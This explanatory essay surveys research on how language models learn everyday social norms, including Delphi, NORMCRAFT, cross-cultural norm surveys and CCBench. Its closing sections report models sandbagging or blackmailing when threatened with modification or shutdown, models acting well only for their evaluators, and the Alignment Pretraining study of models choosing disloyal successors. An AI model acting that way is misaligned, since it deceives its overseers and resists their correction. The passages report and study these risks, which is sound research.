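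### What a majority label can hide

A 60–40 split among annotators can arise in several ways. They might all accept the norm "ask before you go ahead", but the description might not say whether the person asked. If 60% assume the person didn't, one more sentence would bring all the annotators into agreement. Alternatively, 60% might believe that customers must be served in order of arrival, and 40% that the sickest should be served first. More detail would not reconcile these groups, because they hold opposed norms. The majority label is "wrong" in both cases.

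Opposed norms become harder to see when researchers add more descriptions that divide people in the same way. Suppose that in a second description the pharmacist sends the father to the back of the queue, and in a third a customer refuses to let him through. The larger group approves of both acts and the smaller group condemns them. All three majority labels then fit the norm of serving people in order of arrival. A hundred such labels would look consistent, and a model trained on them would learn the larger group's norm as if everyone held it.

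Keeping the tally instead of the majority label preserves the 40% minority and allows a fairer test, using cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the verdicts, where p is the probability the model gave to each one, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that assigns 60% probability to "wrong" scores 0.67 on the divided case, while one that assigns 99% scores 1.85. Measured against the majority label, both would be equally accurate.

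If a model gives a verdict a probability of 0.5, it may have learned that half the community holds this view, or it may lack information about what the community thinks. Lourie and colleagues distinguished these cases by having the model output a positive number α for each verdict. The expected share for a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means more confidence in that share. For the man at the counter, outputs of 6 and 4 would mean about 60%, give or take 15 points, while outputs of 60 and 40 would narrow the margin to 5 points. This training lowered RoBERTa's cross-entropy on the anecdotes only slightly, from 1.046 to 1.030, and the estimated best possible value was 0.742.

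A tally still omits who disagreed. If the same 40 people dissent in every case about illness and queues, they probably share a norm, but if different people dissent each time, the cases may be unclear. Researchers can tell these apart only by linking each person's answers across cases. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* took this approach with the 30 forum members who had commented most on the posts in Social Chemistry 101, and tried to explain each person's judgements instead of averaging them.

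### Delphi

The best-known model of this kind is Delphi, which also supplied the moral judgements for training the game agent GALAD. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took a language model already trained on commonsense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements from sources including Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Moral Stories. A user types in an action, and Delphi answers with a short verdict such as "It's rude".

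Delphi's judgements matched the crowd's labels on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so Delphi had the advantage of having already been trained on the sort of answers the judges gave, as the comic classifier had with *Goofus & Gallant*. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models need explicit teaching from "moral textbooks". They based that conclusion on GPT-3, and later models have learned a good deal about norms without judged examples.

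Delphi was often sensitive to context. It labelled mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A simple list of good and bad words would not produce all these answers.

Other changes of wording exposed gaps. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* mentions that Delphi rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes a test about Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wrong. The verdicts changed in a sensible direction, but hardly anyone would set the limit that high. Few of the people who wrote the training judgements had probably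 considered presents costing millions.

Delphi also handled excuses unreliably. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged, in remarks quoted by Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, that it struggled with unlawful acts. For example, being in a hurry should not excuse running a red light, but an emergency might. The model has to tell good reasons from bad ones, even though they are often worded alike. It would face the same difficulty with a customer who jumps a queue "because my son was ill" and one who does so "because my son was bored".

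After the public demonstration opened in October 2021, visitors could fairly easily get racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts, according to the Carnegie Council article. The developers added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required users to accept a set of conditions before asking anything.

Talat and colleagues made a more general objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that even if Delphi predicted judgements perfectly, it could only mimic the crowd workers who supplied them, and polling the same people would give about the same distribution of answers. But Delphi presented its predictions as moral verdicts, such as "It's wrong", under a name that alludes to an oracle.

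In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defended Delphi as a descriptive model, meaning one that predicts people's judgements. They placed it within a method proposed by the philosopher John Rawls, which collects many people's considered judgements and tests them against principles of justice, sometimes correcting the judgements and sometimes the principles. They meant Delphi as a first step in collecting those judgements. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), opens with the practical point that millions of people already rely on AI systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions.

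The defence is convincing against the charge that the researchers mistook survey results for ethics, but less so about the answers users saw. "It's wrong" does not show whose judgement it is or how many people share it, and it sounds as certain when annotators split 60–40 as when they all agree. "Most of our annotators would object" would fit the descriptive aim better. The practical argument is a good reason to study how machines make moral judgements, but it also makes the wording more important, because people who rely on the answers may treat a local majority as an authority. For learning norms, though, mimicking a population is close to the goal, provided the developer knows which population it is.

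### Recovering the norm behind contrasting actions

The format of Moral Stories is useful because a verdict alone doesn't state the rule behind it. Each narrative gives a situation, an intention, an action that follows a norm and one that diverges from it. In the pharmacy example, the situation might be a long line, and the man's intention might be to get medicine quickly for a sick child. In the first action, he asks whether he may go ahead. In the second, he walks straight to the counter. Since the rest is the same, the contrast suggests that people should ask before going ahead. If the first action were joining the end of the line, the contrast would suggest that people should wait their turn. The choice of actions to contrast therefore affects the scope of the norm.

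Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the norm that applies to a scenario. They started with 6,536 statements of norms, and their final training set covers 610 of these, from 124 countries and regions. For each of the 610, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote one or more scenarios in which a person had not yet acted, had followed the norm or had violated it. Qwen3.5-9B had to produce the same underlying norm in each case, which teaches it not to confuse what someone did with what people expect. The 1,290 training examples included 610 violations, most paired with an explanation of how the conduct conflicted with the norm.

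Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, compared the generated norms with reference norms and scored them from 0 to 1. The middle column below shows the original model with three worked examples in its prompt:

| Test | Original model | With three examples | After NORMCRAFT training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New norms, built like the training data | 0.660 | 0.763 | 0.828 |
| SafeWorld, questions about cultural norms | 0.478 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
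| CultureBank, requests for cultural advice | 0.463 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
| Moral Stories | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.831 |

Training helped most on scenarios built in the same way as the training data. Elsewhere it helped only slightly more than giving the model three examples, except on Moral Stories, where the examples worked better. The original model also scored high on Moral Stories, so it had already learned many everyday norms.

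Zhang and colleagues then gave the generated norms to a second, smaller model, which used them to answer users' questions without being retrained. On SafeWorld, the share of its answers containing at least one claim that matched the reference norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. The same trained generator improved the answers of all fourteen models the researchers tried on this benchmark, and the smallest models generally gained the most. Another advantage of a written norm is that people can read it and object to it before a machine acts on it.

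Two human annotators checked 200 answers to 50 of the SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which system had produced them. They found a matching claim in 51% of the unguided answers, 73% of those guided by NORMCRAFT, and 75% of those guided by the original model with three examples in its prompt. The results confirm that generated norms helped, but the difference between the two guided systems was well within the margin of error, so they do not show that the special training was better than a good prompt.

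The larger limitation is that no person judged the training scenarios. Claude wrote the scenarios and the target norms and reviewed the results, so its cultural assumptions could affect every stage. The reference norms may also omit practices that people accept, and matching them does not show that the community approves. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a system could portray a country as culturally uniform or turn a common practice into an obligation. They suggest letting users contest a norm or decline advice based on it.

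### What people ask for advice about

Lourie and colleagues used real anecdotes partly because they expected reporting bias to distort both fiction and non-fiction. But people who seek advice also select what they write about. They rarely ask strangers whether to steal medicine, because they already know the answer. They also rarely ask whether to have a prescription ready, because they don't care enough about the question. They post about conflicts that matter to them and seem open to argument. In the Scruples pairs, the most common words in the main topics included "friend", "girlfriend", "family" and "parents".

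Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, examined which values conflict in 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. They used GPT-4o to label the main value behind each of the two options in a dilemma, and two of the researchers accepted 92% of the 800 labels they checked. In the forums for friendship advice and for advice from men or from women, the most frequent conflicts set security against respect, connection or commitment. In the careers forum, they set stability or security against growth, self-actualisation or advancement.

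The study did not compare these dilemmas with ones that people never post, so it cannot measure how much the forums over-represent such conflicts, but it does show that the mix of conflicts depends on the forum. More than half of the dilemmas came from the forum for asking women, which also had the widest variety of conflicts. The combined posts would give a model many more examples about security in relationships than posts from the careers forum alone. Neither source would contain much about strangers in a queue, because strangers seldom matter enough to each other for their conflicts to become dilemmas.

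Chen and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose between the two options. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. In the man's case, that might mean advising him to be more assertive at the counter, whatever the other customers thought. The researchers worry that such advice could make people's values more alike. However, they did not record which options the posters or commenters preferred, so it is unclear whether the models' choices differ from theirs.

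## What language models learn about norms from ordinary text

Qwen3.5-9B was already good at naming the norm behind an everyday story before Zhang and colleagues trained it on norms. It presumably learned to do this while being trained to predict text. People rarely write rules down, but they describe each other's conduct all the time, and a model can only predict those descriptions well if it can predict how people will respond to what someone does.

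### Predicting the reaction

During training, a language model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that came next. Accounts of behaviour often describe an act and then someone's reaction to it. If a story begins "He walked past everyone to the counter, and the woman at the front", the next words are more likely to be "glared at him" than "thanked him".

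Suppose half the stories in a collection describe someone walking past a line and half describe someone joining the end of one. Somebody gets annoyed in 60% of the first group and 2% of the second. A model that ignores the act can do no better than give annoyance a probability of 31% every time, which results in a cross-entropy of 0.62. A model that distinguishes the two acts can reduce that to 0.39. Training therefore favours the distinction, although nobody has labelled either act right or wrong.

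A model could predict some stories about queues by memorising that "glared" often follows "walked past". But people also walk past a line to leave the shop, or because a clerk has called their number, and then nobody glares. A model that has learned something about taking turns will predict these stories better than one that has learned only pairs of phrases. The model also has to predict apologies, excuses and punishments. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue that social intelligence requires both the ability to recognise a norm and expectations about who will enforce it and how, which they call "metanorms".

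The model learns how writers describe people's reactions, which may not be how people usually react. Stories rarely mention a customer who sees someone push into a queue and says nothing, so the model may overestimate how often people glare.

In a 2022 study of BERT, Schramowski and colleagues gave early evidence that text prediction teaches something of this sort. BERT represents each sentence as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. They found a single direction in this space that roughly ordered actions from those people say one should do to those people say one shouldn't. The measure was crude, since it gave each action one score and mostly ignored the setting, but it came from a model that had no training on human feedback.

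### Models compared with individual people

Everyday norms depend heavily on the setting. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models could take the setting into account. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, belching and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In an earlier survey, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario had about 40 ratings.

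The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times and averaged the answers. They then measured how far each model's estimates and each person's own ratings were from the survey averages.

| Model | Average distance from the survey average | People it beat | People it beat when its estimates were whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
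| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column makes the comparison fairer, because people could give only whole numbers. GPT-5 ordered the scenarios best. Its estimates explained 91% of the variation in the averages, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5, but they were further from the actual figures.

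These models probably didn't learn every scenario separately, since hardly anyone can have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview. They must have combined what they learned about puzzles with what they learned about interviews. However, a formula that simply added a score for the behaviour to a score for the setting might also do well on this test, because fighting is bad almost everywhere and almost anything is acceptable in one's own room. Scenarios are harder when the setting changes what the behaviour means.

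The models tended to make the same mistakes, and the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. People gave mumbling at the movies a middling 4.0, but all four models rated it below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings reflected the word's negative connotations and not the fact that mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, perhaps because it is common in fiction and other viewers there seldom object. Three of them greatly underestimated how acceptable people find reading in church. People who rated it probably thought of hymns and prayers, while the models' ratings may reflect reading something like a novel. These explanations are guesses, but they fit a learner that relies on written accounts, because people seldom write about routine behaviour such as a congregation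 reading the responses.

### Predicting an average and judging well

Each model estimated the average rating other people would give, while each person rated how appropriate the behaviour was. Strimling and colleagues defend comparing the two by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is mainly a report of what the person takes the shared standard to be. That is partly true, but someone who hates whistling may rate it low while knowing that most people don't mind it.

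A model can come closer to the average rating than most people do, even if those people all perceive the norm equally well. If ratings of a scenario follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average. An estimate that is 0.7 points off is therefore closer than most people's ratings. Individual differences cancel out in the average, so a model that estimates it can have this advantage without being any wiser than the individuals.

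In a follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) removed the mismatch between the tasks. They asked 320 people to estimate the average for the same 555 scenarios and compared their estimates with those of six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though they were asked to estimate an average.

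However, people made different mistakes from each other, so combining their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Combining the models' estimates helped little. The error correlations in the 2025 study, which average about 0.49, may explain why. By the formula for the effective number of accounts, four estimates with errors this correlated are worth only about 1.6 independent ones. A developer who checks one model's estimate of a norm against another's therefore gets much less independent confirmation than it seems. The most accurate method was to combine people's estimates with models' estimates.

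None of this shows that the models judge conduct better than people do. Suppose half the customers at a pharmacy would rate letting a sick child's father go first at 9, and the other half would rate it at 1. A perfect prediction of the average is 5, which nobody would give. A customer who answers 9 is four points off but may have the best argument. Anyone who objected to a cruel custom that most of their neighbours accepted would also score badly.

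### Where the knowledge could have come from

Strimling and colleagues conclude that a model can learn norms from statistical patterns in language alone. The four models could have learned what they knew from written accounts, but the study does not rule out two other sources.

Earlier surveys are one possible source of the models' knowledge of norms. The behaviours, settings and rating scale in this survey extend a study that Price and Bouffard published in 1974, and psychologists have used similar questions since. If the training text contained tables of such ratings, a model could have learned some answers directly. The models made large errors on particular scenarios, so they probably had not memorised this survey, but they might have picked up related results.

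Chat models can also learn norms from human feedback. Developers train them further on people's judgements of their answers, and those judgements reflect the raters' ideas about what is polite, offensive or sensible. A model could learn American norms this way even if it had learned little about them from the original text.

Different experiments would test each explanation:

| Source of the knowledge | Experiment that would test it | What the result would be if the source mattered |
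|---|---|---|
| Written accounts | Train models from scratch on the same text, with accounts of certain norms removed or with accounts of an invented norm added | Knowledge of those norms falls or appears |
| Surveys and published answers | Compare scenarios from published surveys with new ones that people rate after the model's training has ended | The model does better on the published scenarios |
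| Human feedback | Give the same scenarios to a model before and after its feedback training | Most of the knowledge appears only afterwards |

The experiment on accounts is the most expensive, and it needs an invented norm to be convincing, because even if a developer removed every story about pharmacy queues, the model could still learn the norm from stories about bus stops. The experiment on feedback is cheaper, but the original model may have learned a norm and still fail to answer a direct question about it. A fair test would measure what the model has learned in another way, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "glared at him" and "thanked him".

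Strimling and colleagues tested only commercial chat models, which had learned from huge collections of text and then from feedback, so we can't tell from the scores which part of the training taught the models norms. The study of BERT is some evidence that a model can learn a rough ordering of actions from text alone. The informal trials of GPT-3 on Kasparov's motives are weak evidence that feedback affects how well a model uses what it has learned. It is plausible that models learn norms from accounts of behaviour, because such accounts vastly outnumber tables of ratings, but this remains an inference.

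### The same questions in ninety societies

Americans have written a lot of the text that models learn from, so American norms are the easiest test. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, pointed out that research on the moral content of English-language models had mostly ignored how morals vary between cultures. They examined whether such models captured differences between countries on contested issues such as divorce and homosexuality.

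The broadest test so far concerns more ordinary conduct. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. It covered 150 scenarios, made from 15 behaviours in 10 settings. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario in each society, and compared the estimates with the survey in three ways:

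| Model | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Correlation across societies for one scenario | Estimated spread between societies as a share of the surveyed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The first column shows that a model can usually identify which behaviours a society finds worse than others. This may require little knowledge of the society, since shouting is ruder than talking nearly everywhere. The second column shows how well the model can identify which societies mind a given behaviour more. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations in this second column only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

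Eriksson and colleagues also emphasise the last column, which shows that all four models underestimated the differences between societies. Some of this may be reasonable, because a forecaster who is unsure of a pattern makes smaller errors by keeping guesses close to the overall average. If guesses have a correlation of 0.27 with the truth, the squared error is smallest when they vary about 27% as much as the truth does. GPT-5's estimates varied 49% as much, which was too much given their accuracy, so exaggerating the differences further would make the estimates worse.

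The models did much better on some behaviours than on others, which suggests that they hadn't memorised this survey, since a model that had would have reproduced the differences between societies for all the behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models were generally more accurate for behaviours that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues predicted this before testing the last three models and confirmed it in all three. They suggest that writers discuss cultural differences about vulgarity more openly. That would fit models that learn norms from written accounts, because a traveller is more likely to mention that couples don't kiss in public than that people are quiet on buses. But the study covered only 15 behaviours, and nobody counted how often text mentions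 each of them.

Models seem to be less accurate about thinly documented societies, but this is hard to establish. Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77 between a country's score on the Human Development Index and the model's error. People in more developed societies also drew sharper distinctions between scenarios, and their ratings were closer to those of other societies. Adjusting for these two properties removed most or all of the relationship. Development and sharp distinctions occur together so often that the data can't cleanly separate their effects. The study therefore shows that the models were less accurate about less developed societies, but not that a shortage of text was the reason.

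In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) report a clearer divide. They compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 nations, and found that the models represented the moral values of Western societies more accurately and stereotyped other societies, especially in the Middle East. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on what appears to be the same research, adds that the models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures. The research covered broad moral values, which could partly explain why its results differ from those of the study of everyday behaviour.

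All these societies are large or accessible enough for researchers to survey. Models may learn even less about the small communities that outsiders know mainly from ethnographies.

When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, the models' answers resembled their own estimates for the United States. The United States was the closest match for three of the models and the second closest, after Australia, for Claude Opus 4.6. But the answers were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th among the 90 societies, depending on the model. A user who doesn't mention a country therefore gets answers similar to the model's estimates for the United States. Feedback training may contribute to this. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) suggests, as a possible explanation of its results, that models with heavy instruction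 training settle on Western defaults and become less responsive to cultural prompts.

Asking in the local language, which might bring out what the model has read in that language, has had mixed results as a remedy. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies found models often do better on questions about a culture in its own language, but not always when there is little text in that language. In the study of everyday norms, asking in local languages raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the societies look less alike, though some of the extra variation was spurious. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, using each country's own language brought the differences closer to the surveyed ones for only two of the four models. Algerians and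 Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the differences between them, whether asked in English or Arabic. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, likewise found that a model's moral judgements varied between languages without reproducing the differences between countries.

The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed over time. Twenty-six of the societies had taken part in a similar survey around 2000 to 2003, so the researchers asked the models to estimate the ratings twenty years earlier. When the researchers left out the scenarios about headphones, which have become much more common, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated changes were clearly related to the measured ones. Because training text mixes accounts from many decades, a model that can't tell when a norm changed may describe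 one that people have abandoned.

The models may have learned more than their answers showed, since Eriksson and colleagues say they can't distinguish missing knowledge from prompts that failed to draw it out. The survey samples were also unrepresentative, with students making up 70% on average. But students' ratings were almost identical to everyone's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Cultural differences are regular enough to predict. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple theory that accounts for 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviours in 42 societies. The theory uses how much concern a behaviour arouses, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that type.

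### Norms that a user only hints at

People keep some of their community's customs and drop others, so knowing a country's average would not be enough to advise someone from that country. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which customs a person keeps. The researchers created 60 fictional people from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each person followed some health-related norms and avoided others. For example, one might defer to elders about treatment, while another might prefer to decide alone.

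Every persona had 18 earlier conversations with an AI system, which hinted at these preferences without naming the person's background. The model under test then answered 52 real questions from health forums. Another model, GPT-5.2, checked each answer against a list of ways to accommodate the persona's preferences. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models under test, with these results:

| What the model received with the question | Accommodated norms the persona follows | Accommodated the persona's wish to avoid norms |
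|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The top row explains most of the right-hand column. A model that knows nothing about the person gives standard Western advice, which happens to suit people who don't follow the norms. The conversations made little difference to either result. Varadarajan and colleagues found the lowest scores for Afghan personas, whose combined score averaged 8.8 out of 100. They suggest that this is because training text represents cultures unevenly, but they did not test that explanation.

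The bottom row suggests that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. Even with an explicit list of what the person wanted, GPT-5.2 accommodated less than a quarter of the norms they follow. The low figures may partly reflect the test, since a good answer about a rash may have no natural place for a custom about elders. The researchers chose questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but a model can overestimate relevance. When people checked 50 answers, they agreed with the automatic verdict only 62% to 64% of the time, and with each other 74% of the time.

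### Knowing a norm and following it

Accurate knowledge of norms could make alignment easier. A developer whose model already understands pushing in does not have to supply every case, which eases Soares's worry about gaps in the training examples. A short instruction or a few corrections might be enough to get the model to act on a concept it already has. The model could also warn people when following an instruction would break a norm they had forgotten to mention. If Armstrong is right that language models contain the normative assumptions people use to interpret each other, those assumptions would also help with inferring goals.

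Häggström's (2025) blog post about the 2025 study, *LLM knowledge of social norms*, argues that knowing a norm doesn't make anyone inclined to follow it. He praises the study but objects to a post by three of its authors, which he thinks risks conflating knowledge of norms with the inclination to follow them. People often break norms they understand. Häggström adds that models have hidden their abilities or resorted to blackmail in experiments that threatened them with modification or shutdown, and he has little doubt that they knew this violated social norms. He thinks that, without a solution to alignment, a superintelligent system would probably know social norms but not be inclined to follow them.

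Häggström quotes a comparison Eliezer Yudkowsky made in a 2025 interview. Imperial China chose its officials by an examination that included essays on Confucian ethics. The examination selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but that skill did not make them ethical. Similarly, a model that gives admirable answers in an ethics test may have learned only what its evaluators approve of.

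The comparison is persuasive about tests but less persuasive about how a gap between knowledge and motive would arise. Examination candidates had ambitions before they read Confucius, whereas a model gets its knowledge and its tendencies from the same training. Whether the gap appears depends on whether that training connects the model's behaviour to the norm itself or to the approval of whoever is evaluating its answers. Both lead to the same conduct as long as someone is checking, and a model that predicts reactions well can satisfy either. For example, a robot at the pharmacy that knows people object to queue-jumping can also predict fairly well when nobody would notice it.

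Knowing a norm therefore helps mainly to prevent violations that come from ignorance. It does little to prevent deliberate ones and may make them harder to detect. CCBench also shows that a model with no bad motive can fail to act on a norm because it gives its usual answer.

### Accounts of how AI systems behave

Text might shape a model's inclinations as well as its knowledge. When a chat model answers, it in effect predicts what an AI assistant would say next, and much writing about AI systems describes them lying, seizing power or refusing to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such accounts affect a model's choices.

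Researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and menacing artificial beings, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, while the other's showed them behaving well and explained why they had rejected the alternative.

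The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the goals its developers specified or to its own. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action:

| Training text | Situations that the invented documents covered | Situations that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
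| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The left-hand column of results is weaker evidence than the other because it covers situations the training documents had described, with an average of about 2,800 matching documents of each type per situation. In situations the documents had not described, accounts of good conduct reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while accounts of bad conduct made no difference. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with no accounts of AI systems in difficult situations has little to guide its choices, while their good examples often showed a system considering the harmful action and deciding against it.

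All four models were trained on much the same text about human conduct, so they had probably learned about equally well what people expect of each other. Their choices still varied widely with the text about AI systems in their training. This supports Häggström's distinction, although the study did not measure the models' knowledge of norms. It also suggests that written accounts can influence a model's conduct when the model treats them as being about itself.

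The effect persisted after further training on conversations and human-style preferences. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good accounts chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Less predictably, the model trained on the bad accounts also behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text after the further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad conduct early may make it easier to train away later.

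A developer could use this method without starting again. Adding the good accounts only in the last 1% of the initial training gave a rate of 15.2% after the further training, without the instruction, compared with 13.2% when the accounts were present throughout. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

These small models chose the decent option in multiple-choice questions, which is close to what Yudkowsky's examiners measured. A model this size is unlikely to be concealing other motives, but the result doesn't show what a much more capable system would do with tools and a long task. The researchers also left out some of the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. In another test, the good accounts didn't prevent a known problem in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave much more generally.
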